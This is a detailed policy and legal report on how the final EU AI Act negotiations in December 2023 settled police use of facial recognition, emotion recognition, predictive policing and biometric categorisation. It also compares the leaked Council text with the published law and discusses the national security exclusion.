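# Police uses of AI in the final EU AI Act negotiations, December 2023

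## What each side wanted before the final talks, 2021 to November 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the last political negotiation over its content ran from 6 to 8 December 2023. The longest dispute in that negotiation was over whether police may use AI to identify people in public by their faces, infer emotions, predict who will commit a crime, or sort people by traits such as race and religion. By the summer of 2023, the European Parliament and the member state governments had taken opposite positions on most of these uses. By the end of November, members of Parliament were considering concessions on live facial recognition, while several governments were asking for more.

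### How the EU makes a law, and how this one sorts AI

An EU law of this kind needs the approval of both the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU (the Council), which represents the 27 national governments. Each first adopts its own version of the Commission's proposal. Their negotiators then meet the Commission behind closed doors, in sessions known as trilogues, until they agree on a common text, and both bodies vote on it. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led for Parliament as co-rapporteurs. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2023, negotiated for the governments. Coreper, the committee of member state ambassadors, set its negotiating position.

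The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk, which *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso) lists as minimal, limited, high and unacceptable. Systems in the top tier are illegal. High-risk systems stay legal, but their makers and users take on duties, so police can keep using them with added paperwork and supervision. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the version that governments adopted, requires the maker of a high-risk system to assess risks, test the system before selling it, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. A face identification system must also be able to log when someone used it, which database they searched, which footage produced a match and who checked the result.

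Most of the argument concerned remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, usually by face, by comparing them with a database without their active involvement. Live identification ("real-time" in the law) does this as people pass the camera. Retrospective identification ("post" in the law) does it with existing material, such as CCTV recordings or footage from private devices.

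The Commission treated live use as the more serious intrusion because a live match has immediate consequences and leaves little room to check or correct it (printed in European Parliament, 2024). Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now thought lawmakers had this backwards. In Computer Weekly's *MEPs vote in raft of amendments to EU AI Act*, he called retrospective use "much more dangerous" because it lets police use years of stored footage and photographs to take away people's anonymity.

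### Three formal positions

The Commission proposed to ban police from using live identification in publicly accessible spaces, except for three purposes. Police could use it to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children, and to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety. They could also use it to look for suspects in any of the 32 types of offence on the European arrest warrant list, provided the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years.

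A judge or an independent administrative authority would have to approve each use beforehand, although in an emergency police could start first and request approval during or after the operation. The exceptions would apply only in countries that passed a law allowing them, so a country could keep live identification banned by not passing one.

The Commission was more lenient on the other police uses. It classed retrospective identification, emotion recognition by police (inferring a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as face or voice) and individual predictive policing (estimating the risk that a particular person will offend) as high-risk. It regulated biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their biometric data, even less strictly. A heading in the high-risk list mentioned categorisation, but the only entry under it covered identification. The European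 Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) therefore applied only transparency rules to categorisation.

Governments adopted their position on 6 December 2022, keeping the Commission's structure but loosening several of its conditions. Under their text, a threat no longer had to be imminent to justify live identification, and threats to health or critical infrastructure also counted. Police could also use live identification to find people who had a sentence to serve, and suspects in offences outside the list of 32 if those offences were punishable by at least five years in prison.

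The governments also narrowed the definition of live identification. The Commission had included short delays so that police could not escape the ban by waiting a little. The Council of the EU covered only identification that happens "instantaneously or near instantaneously". Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung, 2023) defended this wording in a written answer to its parliament, saying it was clear enough because an explanatory passage elsewhere in the text dealt with evasion. The Council was stricter than the Commission on one point. In an emergency, police had to seek approval while they were still using the system, and stop at once if they did not get it.

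The Council's text also relaxed some of the high-risk duties for police. It required two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acted on it, but allowed exceptions where this was disproportionate under EU or national law. It exempted police, border, immigration and asylum authorities from registering their use of high-risk systems in the EU database, and excluded national security from the Act.

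In June 2023 Parliament, by contrast, deleted all three exceptions for live identification, together with the rules on approval, and extended the ban from police to anyone using the technology in a publicly accessible space. It also banned retrospective identification in such spaces, except that police could, with prior judicial approval, run a targeted search of recordings in connection with a specific serious crime that had already taken place. Members added bans on individual predictive policing, on categorisation by sensitive traits, and on emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education. They also banned the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases.

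| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification | Banned for police, with three exceptions | Banned for police, with wider exceptions | Banned for everyone, no exceptions |
| Retrospective identification | High-risk | High-risk | Banned, except for police pursuing a serious past crime with judicial approval |
| Emotion recognition by police | High-risk | High-risk | Banned |
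| Individual predictive policing | High-risk | High-risk | Banned |
| Biometric categorisation | Transparency rules | Neither banned nor high-risk | Banned for sensitive traits |

### The June votes and the reasons behind them

Parliament adopted its text on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The vote on live identification was closer. The European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group, had tabled an amendment to let police use it to find missing people, stop terrorist attacks and trace suspects subject to a European arrest warrant. This was close to what the Commission had proposed two years before. Members rejected the amendment, with 335 votes for the full ban and 235 against, as Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso reported. They also voted down, by 327 to 233, an EPP recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) stating that in extraordinary circumstances the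 risks could be "outweighed by the substantial benefits to society". Benifei accused the EPP of going back on a compromise that the groups had reached in committee.

Still, about two in five of the members who took a side had opposed the full ban. In October, Tudorache told Fleming-Jones, in *EU AI Act nearing agreement despite three key roadblocks*, that the EPP and other groups evidently thought the prohibition went too far, and that any deal had to be able to pass Parliament. He also thought that the disputes over police use were connected and could be settled together, and that no institution should negotiate from red lines.

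The two camps agreed about the risks of live identification more than the votes suggest. The Commission had written in 2021 that it could make much of the population feel under constant surveillance and discourage people from assembling in public. Parliament's majority kept that reasoning and also warned that the technology gives whoever deploys it "a position of uncontrollable power", and that its inaccuracies can produce biased results by age, ethnicity, sex or disability. Tudorache denied that members had neglected safety, and pointed to the retrospective searches that police could still make after a serious crime.

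The two sides disagreed about whether anything could outweigh these harms. The Commission and governments held that finding victims, stopping attacks and catching serious offenders could outweigh them, if the law defined the cases narrowly. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice president, repeated this argument after the June vote. According to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*, she wanted "strict guardrails" that would confine live use to situations such as terrorism or missing children.

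### The trade floated in November

In November 2023 a proposal circulated inside Parliament to trade the full ban on live identification for other prohibitions. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* relayed the terms from the Brussels outlet Euractiv. Police could have tracked suspects live only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least five years. The offences named included terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, hostage-taking, child sexual exploitation, trafficking in people, drugs or weapons, and crimes under the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court, such as genocide.

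Before using a system, police would have to register it in the EU's public database and assess its effect on fundamental rights. A judicial authority would have to approve each use, but in exceptional cases police could get that approval afterwards, within 48 hours. National authorities would supervise all of this.

In return Parliament would get its ban on face scraping, a ban on categorisation that infers private matters such as voting or sexuality, and a ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education. The offer was much less than Parliament had voted for in June. As Biometric Update described it, it no longer included the ban members had wanted on emotion recognition by police and border authorities. Predictive policing was still unsettled.

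In mid-November co-rapporteur Tudorache told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that Parliament's position on police use of remote identification had not changed, and his fellow co-rapporteur Benifei said that Parliament "can't concede too much on law enforcement". But both wanted an agreement, and Tudorache described 6 December as "the last date". He expected to settle the dispute over police use in parallel with two others, over the rules for large general-purpose AI models and the balance between national and EU enforcement. Negotiators could therefore trade a concession on one issue for a concession on another.

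Campaigners thought the concession would leave the ban with little effect. Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, argued that police cannot look for one suspect in a public space without scanning everyone there. Judicial approval does not really resolve this objection. Limits on time and place reduce the number of people scanned, but the system still compares everyone who walks past the camera with the list.

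In *The EU wants to make facial recognition history*, Jakubowska also pointed to Serbia, whose government had twice used the Commission's draft exceptions to try to legalise thousands of facial recognition cameras. Serbia is outside the EU, so this is better evidence of how a government might borrow the wording than of how EU courts would apply it.

Leufer had told Computer Weekly in the spring that he worried about the expense of live identification. Police would have to install or buy the equipment even if they could use it only in rare cases, and they would then want results that justified the spending. Nobody could test this prediction in 2023, but it explains why campaigners cared so little how narrow the exceptions were.

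### What governments said in Coreper

The main source for the governments' side of these weeks is a set of leaked internal documents from Coreper. Investigate Europe, a team of investigative journalists, obtained the documents, analysed more than 100 of them and published its findings shortly before the Act's first bans took effect in February 2025. Its account relies on minutes and interviews, some anonymous, and quotes the minutes only in fragments. The governments of France, Greece, Italy and Portugal did not respond to its requests for comment.

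According to the minutes of a meeting in late November 2023, the ambassadors of France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary all wanted a longer list of crimes for which police could use live identification. Several states wanted dozens of additions, though Investigate Europe does not break these down by country. In December 2022, governments had likewise asked for all 32 arrest-warrant offences and more. With a trade under discussion in Parliament, the dispute had shifted to how many crimes would qualify if Parliament accepted any live use at all, and the two sides were still far apart on that.

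Greece, one of the main points of arrival for migrants in the EU, supported the longer list. Its ambassador also "demanded an explicit exclusion" of prisons and border zones from any ban, which would have let the authorities identify people there in real time, including refugees and asylum seekers. The same leaked papers record several governments resisting bans on emotion recognition and crime prediction.

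Investigate Europe does not name Germany among the states on this point, and Germany's position is partly on the public record. In the summer of 2023, members of the opposition party Die Linke asked the government how its support for retrospective identification fitted with its coalition agreement, which rejected biometric capture for surveillance. The government replied in August that there was no contradiction. It wrote that it had asked in the negotiations only that EU law not rule out retrospective identification, for example when investigators evaluate evidence. Any use in Germany, it added, would still need a legal basis that satisfied the constitution.

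The questioners also asked whether the government supported the clause that let each country authorise live identification. The government referred them to the opening remarks of its reply, which said that talks were continuing and that Germany had approved the Council's position while noting room for improvement. That position allowed police to identify people live, but the government declined to say whether it wanted this power for German police.

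## The three days of talks and the exceptions won for police

The Spanish presidency advised the ambassadors to keep almost all the exceptions for police in a Council of the EU note of 24 November 2023. The ambassadors approved Spain's final negotiating mandate in two sittings, on 29 November and 1 December. Also on 29 November, the network European Digital Rights (EDRi) published its *Civil society statement* (2023), in which 16 groups urged governments to regulate AI effectively in policing, migration control and national security.

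### From Wednesday afternoon to Friday midnight

The last trilogue opened at about 3pm on Wednesday 6 December and ran through the night until about 1pm on Thursday. In those 22 hours, the Brussels news service Agence Europe reported, negotiators settled the rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They had not agreed on policing by the time the session ended. An official who was in the room told Investigate Europe that discussion of the bans began only at 6am, some 15 hours into the session, "after a night of negotiations", when everyone was exhausted.

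*22 hours not enough* (Baccini, 2023) reported that Parliament's negotiators then came under pressure to accept almost all of the governments' position on police use. IAPP (2023) relayed a similar report of a package deal "extremely close to the Council position", which Daniel Leufer of Access Now called "an absolute disgrace". On Thursday afternoon, Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, announced a pause until 9am on Friday. One participant told Reuters that they needed to sleep before they could reassess the texts.

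The package reportedly divided Parliament's side. Co-rapporteurs Tudorache and Benifei had circulated a joint counter-proposal on policing before the talks, according to Digital Watch's *Leading MEPs push back on EU AI rulebook’s law enforcement section*. During the talks, Tudorache seems to have supported the Council's demands for a time, as did Iratxe García Pérez, the Social Democrat group leader, whose party was in government in Spain. Benifei, also a Social Democrat, opposed them. This account comes from Euractiv's reporting, which Henning's *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* summarises with some caution.

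Benifei was willing to accept less than a total ban, though. On Wednesday he had said that Parliament would have to be open to some of the Council's requests, with "independent supervision so that the state does not control itself". In the end Parliament's negotiators agreed on their own list of counter-demands, which included more bans.

Friday went almost entirely to the bans and national security. Negotiators examined proposals in separate rooms between technical meetings, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out*, and the Council was willing to concede on bans that did not affect security. They reached a deal shortly before midnight. *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023) put the total length of the talks at 37 hours. Policing took up most of Friday's 15 hours as well as Thursday morning, so one sleepless night cannot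 explain Parliament's concessions. Agence Europe thought the Council had the upper hand on Friday.

### The Council's leaked text and the published law

After the deal, the German outlet netzpolitik.org published the text that the Council had presented during the talks, under the heading "Prohibitions – final deal". According to a note in the text, the passage on live identification was based on discussions with the other institutions, so it probably already contained some concessions. The table compares the Council's text with Article 5, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, and with the crime list in Annex II of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024).

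| Live identification by police | Council's leaked text | Published law |
|---|---|---|
| Search for victims | Abduction, trafficking, sexual exploitation of women and children | Abduction, trafficking, sexual exploitation of anyone; also missing persons |
| Threat to life or safety | Specific, substantial and imminent | The same |
| Terrorist attack | Specific, genuine and foreseeable threat | Genuine threat, either present or foreseeable |
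| Criminal investigations | Any "natural person" | A person suspected of an offence |
| Crimes that qualify | 19 entries | 16 entries |
| Maximum sentence for the crime | At least four years | At least four years |
| Who authorises | A judicial authority | A judicial authority, or an independent administrative one whose decision is binding |
| Deadline for requesting approval in an emergency | 48 hours | 24 hours |
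| Rights impact assessment in an emergency | Can follow later | Must come first |
| Registration in an emergency | Can follow later | Can follow later |

The timing of each change is harder to establish. In *Europe Advances Its AI Act* (Hendrix, 2023), Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for Euractiv, said that some articles still had no agreed text the day after the deal. But the presidency later said that the work in January only aligned the preamble with articles negotiators had already agreed. The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, helps to date some of the changes, although it is an incomplete summary.

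Parliament's clearest gain was replacing "a natural person" with a person suspected of an offence. Under the leaked wording, police could have scanned crowds for a witness, or for a suspect's friend or relative, if finding that person would help the investigation. The press release already limited this purpose to suspects, so negotiators had probably agreed on the change by Friday night. The change brought the law closer to the Commission's 2021 draft, which had covered only perpetrators and suspects.

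In its note of 24 November, the presidency offered a crime list with 13 entries, including terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping and drug trafficking. Several ambassadors pressed for a longer list, and by the time of the trilogue the Council had added computer crime, environmental crime, organised or armed robbery, arson, sabotage and trafficking in cultural goods. The final law leaves out computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. Robbery and environmental crime are among the examples in Parliament's press release, so they were part of the deal.

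The presidency had also raised the sentence threshold from three years to four in November, and it did not change again. The threshold applies to the maximum penalty in the country concerned, so an environmental offence could justify live identification in one country but not in its neighbour.

The published law is looser than what Parliament announced on two points. Parliament's press release referred to a "specific and present" terrorist threat, but the law also covers a foreseeable threat and does not require it to be specific. Parliament also announced "prior judicial authorisation", and the leaked text let only judges decide. The law also lets an independent administrative authority decide, as the Commission had proposed in 2021. If the announcement was accurate, that option was restored in later drafting. The search for missing persons may also have been added late, since neither December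 text mentions it. The evidence for this is weaker, because the press release also omits threats to life, which are in both the leaked text and the law.

The emergency rules became stricter. Police must request approval within 24 hours, but Article 5 sets no deadline for the answer. If the authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data and the results. They can start using the system before registering it, but no longer before assessing its effect on fundamental rights. Either change could date from Friday's negotiations or from the weeks that followed.

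The Commission's supervision became weaker. The leaked text gave it "systemic oversight and control" of live identification, with the power to open inquiries on its own initiative or after a complaint, but Article 5 of the law has no such clause. The leaked text would also have required national authorities to report the purpose and scope of police use each year, whereas the law specifies only the number of authorisation decisions and their results. In return, police must notify the national data protection authority of each use, as well as the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act nationally. The law also forbids anyone to take a decision with adverse legal effects based on a match alone, a limit the leaked text had placed only on judges.

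### A murder suspect at a railway station

Suppose police learn that a murder suspect will probably pass through a city's main station this evening, and they want to use facial recognition on the cameras there to find him. The Act's preamble lists railway stations as publicly accessible spaces, so the ban applies unless the police meet every condition of the exception.

Police can use live identification only if their country already has a law permitting it, because the Act does not itself authorise any police force to do so. The national law must set out how police request approval, who supervises them, and the purposes and crimes for which they may use the technology. If it covers only terrorism and missing persons, police cannot scan for a murder suspect, even though the Act allows countries to include murder.

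If the national law includes murder, the case fits the purpose of finding a suspect. Murder is on the list, so the police only need to confirm that it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in their country. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the man they are looking for. They could not check every passenger against a database of people with convictions in the hope of finding someone of interest.

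The police must also complete the rights impact assessment and register the system before sending a reasoned request to a judge or the independent authority. The request must include objective evidence or clear indications that the scan is necessary and proportionate. A vague belief that the man sometimes travels by train would be a poor basis for it, but a message in which he arranges to catch the 7pm train would be better and would help the police limit the scan to certain platforms and a couple of hours. The judge has to weigh the harm that could result from not using the system against the consequences for everyone whose rights the scan affects, including the other passengers.

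If the message arrives at 6.40pm, the police can start immediately and request approval by 6.40pm the next day. To use live identification in emergencies this way, a force must already have completed the impact assessment.

When the system reports a match, two competent people should each confirm it before anyone acts, unless the law waives this check. Officers would then need something besides the match before making a decision with legal consequences for the man. If they stop him and he refuses to give his name, the preamble allows them to use their databases to identify him without another authorisation under the Act. Afterwards they notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities, leaving out sensitive operational details.

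### Lighter duties for police systems

Most public bodies must enter their high-risk systems in a public EU database. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities register theirs in a secure section closed to the public, and enter fewer details. This was a concession by the governments, which in 2022 had wanted to exempt these authorities from registering at all. The secure section helps supervisors, but journalists and campaigners still cannot look up which systems a police force uses.

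The waiver of the two-person check seems to let a country drop the check for a whole type of police work, because it covers any case where EU or national law "considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". Bertuzzi guessed in his interview with Hendrix that governments had emergencies in mind, but the wording is not limited to emergencies. The check does not yet bind police, because an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*) postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

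Police can also use some high-risk systems before they pass the conformity assessment normally required before sale or use. The assessment checks a system against the Act's rules on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. A market surveillance authority can authorise this early use for exceptional reasons such as public security. In urgent cases, police can start without authorisation and request it during or after the use. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

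Parliament had wanted a judge to approve exceptions made for public security. The governments refused, but in exchange restored the Commission's power to review the authorisations, a power they had deleted in 2022. They made a similar exchange over supervision. The Council of the EU presidency told ambassadors in January 2024 that the governments had kept all their exceptions for police but had to accept that data protection authorities, or bodies appointed under the same conditions, would supervise high-risk police systems. This came close to the independent supervision that Benifei had asked for on the first day.

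The rights impact assessment was also Parliament's idea. In November the presidency had called some form of it "absolutely necessary" for a deal, while promising governments a version that would be "relatively light and easy to comply with". The assessment covers only what other duties, such as a data protection impact assessment, do not. So although police must always complete it before using live identification, they may not have to do much.

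### The national security exclusion

None of these duties applies to a system that a state uses exclusively for national security. France had pushed for this exemption since at least November 2022, when its representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed France at a later meeting, according to minutes that Investigate Europe obtained. A source on Parliament's side called the battle "one of the toughest" and said Parliament had lost it.

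The governments' 2022 text excluded all activities concerning the military, defence or national security. By late November 2023 the presidency had concluded that Parliament would not accept this. It proposed to exclude only military and defence systems outright, and to add that the Act would not affect the states' powers over "public security or national security". Public security can cover much ordinary police work, so this wording could have left that work outside the Act. The leaked text no longer mentioned public security.

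The announced deal matched the leaked version. eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act*, a legal journal's summary, lists systems "used exclusively for military or defense purposes" as outside the Act, and separately notes that the Act should not affect national powers over national security. The published Article 2(3) excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". National security appears to have been added to the outright exclusion after the announcement. In January the presidency told ambassadors that the clause had been "fine tuned" to match other recent EU laws. The change could matter considerably for surveillance systems, because a general reservation of national powers leaves room to argue that some of the Act's duties still apply, while an outright exclusion leaves very little.

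The exclusion applies regardless of who does the work, so it also covers private contractors. Investigate Europe concluded that police could now freely use AI surveillance on climate protests or political demonstrations if they had national security concerns. Bertuzzi said that governments define national security themselves, and that national courts can apply an exemption written into the Act, whereas a dispute about the EU treaties would go to the EU's Court of Justice. An anonymous lawyer for the EPP group told Investigate Europe that the article "goes against every Constitution".

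Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, argued that an exception in the Act does not make a practice lawful, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou of the University of Amsterdam pointed to limits in EU law as well, citing Court of Justice rulings from 2020 and 2022 on telecoms companies that kept customer data on national security grounds. In her reading, companies that do such work remain subject to EU law, and a state must justify its use of the exception, which courts should interpret narrowly. She meant this as a criticism of Article 2(3), but if she is right, governments cannot rely on the article as freely as its wording suggests. It is unclear whether the court would apply the same reasoning to a law that excludes contractors so explicitly.

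The Act's preamble also counts against the broadest reading of the national security exemption. If a state uses a national security system for law enforcement or public security, even temporarily, the system falls under the Act. Police who scan a demonstration for people wanted for robbery would therefore need the national law, the impact assessment and the authorisation. The exemption would cover the protest example only if national security were the sole purpose.

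Ekker is therefore right that the exclusion gives police no new power. But it removes the Act's requirements to get approval from a judge or independent authority beforehand and to register the system where a supervisor can find it. A government that wrongly invokes national security may never have to defend that choice unless someone discovers the surveillance and sues. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Investigate Europe that oversight in most cases "only kicks in after the violation has taken place". She added that public-sector AI often affects vulnerable people, who may be unable to complain or may not expect to be taken seriously.

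## Emotion recognition, crime prediction and sorting by sensitive traits

The final law also partly bans emotion recognition, individual predictive policing and biometric categorisation by sensitive traits, but leaves police more freedom than Parliament had voted for in June 2023. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education. The ban on crime prediction applies only to predictions based "solely" on certain kinds of information, and the ban on categorisation ends with a hard-to-interpret exception for law enforcement.

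The leaked Council text that Henning published contains drafts of all three bans, but they cover only the use of the systems. The final Article 5 also forbids companies to sell or supply them for the banned purposes. This makes it stricter here than on live identification, where selling the technology stays legal.

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) two days later. The Commission wrote them, after consulting the governments and Parliament, to help the national authorities that enforce the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

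### Emotion recognition

Governments resisted a ban on emotion recognition by police throughout the negotiations. Luca Bertuzzi told Hendrix that they wanted to leave police room to use it. At the Coreper meeting of 29 November 2023, Denmark's ambassador argued that a ban was proportionate only where the technique could lead to discrimination. According to minutes that Investigate Europe obtained, Portugal, Slovakia and the Netherlands sided with Denmark, and all of them were "generally critical" of extending the bans to law enforcement.

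The Council's leaked text limited the ban on emotion recognition to workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The final law keeps those limits almost word for word. Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* attributed the narrowing to pressure from member states. That is consistent with the minutes, although the trade that circulated inside Parliament in November had already excluded police and border authorities from the ban.

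Denmark's condition was easy to meet. The lawmakers wrote in the preamble that emotion recognition can lead to discriminatory outcomes, and recorded "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of the technique, because the way people express emotions varies between cultures, between situations and even within one person. The European Commission cites a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues on the difficulty of inferring emotions from facial movements. Software that misreads a nervous employee will presumably also misread a nervous traveller at a border.

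The lawmakers singled out work and education because of the imbalance of power in both. But people being questioned by police hardly have more power than employees or students. The governments had a better argument about purpose, since spotting someone about to attack a crowd matters more than detecting that a call-centre worker is bored. That argument holds only if the technique can reliably find the attacker, and the lawmakers' own concerns give reason to doubt that it can.

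The Commission lists lie detectors and emotion screening at big events among the law enforcement uses of emotion recognition. Neither falls under the ban. Police could, for example, scan a football crowd for angry faces. The cameras would also pick up security staff, who are at work, but the Commission considers this legal if the system is not aimed at them and the operator makes sure that it does not harm them. Software that detects anger in written messages is not emotion recognition under the Act, because text is not biometric data.

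A police force is also an employer, however, so it cannot use emotion recognition to monitor its own officers. Just before the bans took effect, Investigate Europe reported that it was unclear whether they covered recruitment. The Commission has since said that they do. A force therefore may not use emotion recognition when interviewing job applicants, although its detectives may use it when interviewing suspects.

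Emotion recognition that is not banned is classed as high-risk. The testing and oversight duties for high-risk systems could keep the least reliable products away from police, but the amending regulation of July 2026 postponed those duties. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation also added two bans to Article 5, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but left the three bans discussed here unchanged. For now, the main limits on police use of emotion recognition come from data protection law and national law.

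### Individual predictive policing

Spain was negotiating for all the governments while its own authorities were already using predictive policing algorithms. According to Investigate Europe, the Netherlands is the only other EU country that admits to using them. In October 2023 the Spanish ambassador told Coreper that predictive policing was "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". A month later Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland made similar arguments against a complete ban.

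The European Commission later argued more fully that prediction can help police forces with scarce resources act before a crime happens. It gave the example of OxRec, a tool the Dutch probation service uses to estimate the risk of violent reoffending. It also warned that predictions based on old crime data can reinforce biases and leave out important circumstances that the data do not record.

The Council's leaked text would have banned very little. Police could not have placed someone under criminal investigation solely because of an AI prediction, without reasonable suspicion and without a meaningful human assessment. But they could still have made the prediction and used it to decide whom to watch, stop or visit.

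The final Article 5(1)(d) bans using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling that person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing someone's personal data to evaluate them. In the preamble, the Council of the EU (2024) and Parliament listed nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. They based the ban on the presumption of innocence, which in their view requires judging people on their actual behaviour. The ban also covers companies that make these predictions for police.

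Because of the word "solely", a system can be legal if it also uses other information. A literal reading would make the ban easy to avoid, since a developer could add one trivial variable to a profile. The Commission therefore expects any added information to be "real, substantial and meaningful". Police systems that meet this test are classed as high-risk.

The article also contains an explicit exception that lets police use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. The facts must exist before the software produces its score, so having an officer review the score afterwards is not enough to make its use legal. Investigate Europe therefore oversimplifies when it says the law allows these systems as long as there is human oversight.

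One of the Commission's examples is a police tool that scores children and teenagers for their risk of "future violent and property offending". A child's score can rise because a sibling, friend or parent has a high score. Police then register the children, carry out additional inspections and refer them to youth care services. The Commission considers such a system likely to be illegal. The score rests only on the child's relationships, and no fact connects the child to a crime, so having an officer review every score would make no difference. Under the Council's leaked wording, the same system would probably have been legal, because registering and monitoring a child is not opening a criminal investigation.

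In a contrasting example, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they took part in dark web chats about buying weapons. To help investigators assess the risk, software combines crime forecasts for particular places with number plate readings from the suspects' vehicles. This is legal because the chats link the two people to a specific crime and police knew about them before using the software.

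The Commission is more permissive towards the authorities in some of its other examples. It would let a judge deciding on pre-trial detention consult a risk tool trained on factors such as age group, income and employment status, which are close to the characteristics listed in the preamble. It would also allow software that picks out people in a crowd whose behaviour suggests they are preparing a crime, provided a person reviews the result before anyone acts. This second use is difficult to reconcile with the exception, because the software finds the suspicious behaviour before any person assesses it.

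Forecasts about places fall outside the ban because they do not assess any particular person. Police can use AI to score neighbourhoods for the risk of burglary or knife crime from past crime rates, and send patrols accordingly. Customs officers can use known trafficking routes to predict where drugs will turn up. But if a system uses a neighbourhood's score to rate someone who lives there, that rating is an individual assessment and the ban can apply. Predictions about companies are generally outside the ban too, as are predictions of administrative offences such as minor traffic violations.

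Leaving crime forecasts about places out of the ban makes sense if the concern is the presumption of innocence, since an extra patrol does not accuse anyone, but less sense if the concern is discrimination. If police have recorded more crime in a district because they patrolled it more, officers who follow the forecast will go back there and stop more of its residents.

This was a central complaint in *Partial ban on 'predictive' policing and crime prediction systems* by Fair Trials, a criminal justice campaign group that had called for a ban since 2021. The group pointed out that police across Europe widely use geographic systems, despite evidence that these systems reinforce racism, and judged the agreed ban "significantly weaker" than Parliament's. Its legal officer Griff Ferris still called the partial ban "a small victory".

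Fair Trials wrote this before the final text was public, and it expected further loopholes. It argued that an early Council compromise was too vague to prohibit any of the discriminatory systems then in use in Europe. The final wording does seem to prohibit some real practices, if the Commission is right about the children's scores, but "partial ban" is a fair description. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concluded that the published article does not entirely prohibit crime prediction. Even the Council's press release on the deal, as quoted by Access Now, mentioned only "some cases of predictive policing for individuals". The European Parliament's list of agreed bans did not include crime prediction.

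### Biometric categorisation

Parliament wanted to ban systems that sort people by sensitive traits without their consent. In a note to the Council on 24 November 2023, which Investigate Europe obtained, France responded that it was "very important" to be able to search for people who express a religious belief or political opinion, for instance by wearing a badge or accessory, if they are involved in violent extremism or present a terrorist risk.

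The Council proposed a broader exception during the talks. Its leaked text banned sorting people by race, beliefs, political opinions, union membership or sexuality, except where the trait had "a direct link with a specific crime or threat". A drafting note gave religiously and politically motivated crimes as examples. France had confined its request to people who were themselves extremists or dangerous, but under the Council's wording, a religious motive for the crime might have been enough. After an attack, police could have argued that they needed to search footage for everyone who appeared to share the attacker's faith.

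That exception is not in the final law, and early reports treated the outcome as a win for Parliament. Bertuzzi told Hendrix that after "quite a strong clash" members had managed to ban any system of this kind. Henning also thought they had prevailed, and Parliament's press release listed the ban without an exception. In 2025, however, Investigate Europe wrote that police would be free to use these systems, and to collect image data on anyone or buy data from private companies.

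The disagreement concerns the end of Article 5(1)(g). The article bans systems that categorise people individually, based on their biometric data, to deduce or infer one of the sensitive traits. It then exempts the "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and the "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Neither Bertuzzi nor Henning mentioned such an exemption, but they were describing a deal that still had no final text.

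The wording gives some support to Investigate Europe's reading. The phrase about law enforcement is not expressly limited to lawfully acquired data or to harmless traits such as hair colour. If it covers everything police do with biometric data, the ban hardly affects them. But that exception would be wider than the one the Council sought in the leaked text, which required a direct link between the trait and a specific crime or threat. It would be odd for Parliament to have negotiated that exception away and then accepted a wider one.

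The preamble supports a narrower reading. In it, the Council of the EU and Parliament described the exempt activity as sorting lawfully acquired data, for example by hair or eye colour. The European Commission takes the same view. It says, for example, that police examining suspected child sexual abuse material may filter images by age, gender, eye colour or scars to identify victims, and by the features of abusers' hands to find suspects. None of this requires software to guess anyone's religion or politics. However, the Commission does not explain what the separate phrase about law enforcement adds, so a police force could still try to rely on it.

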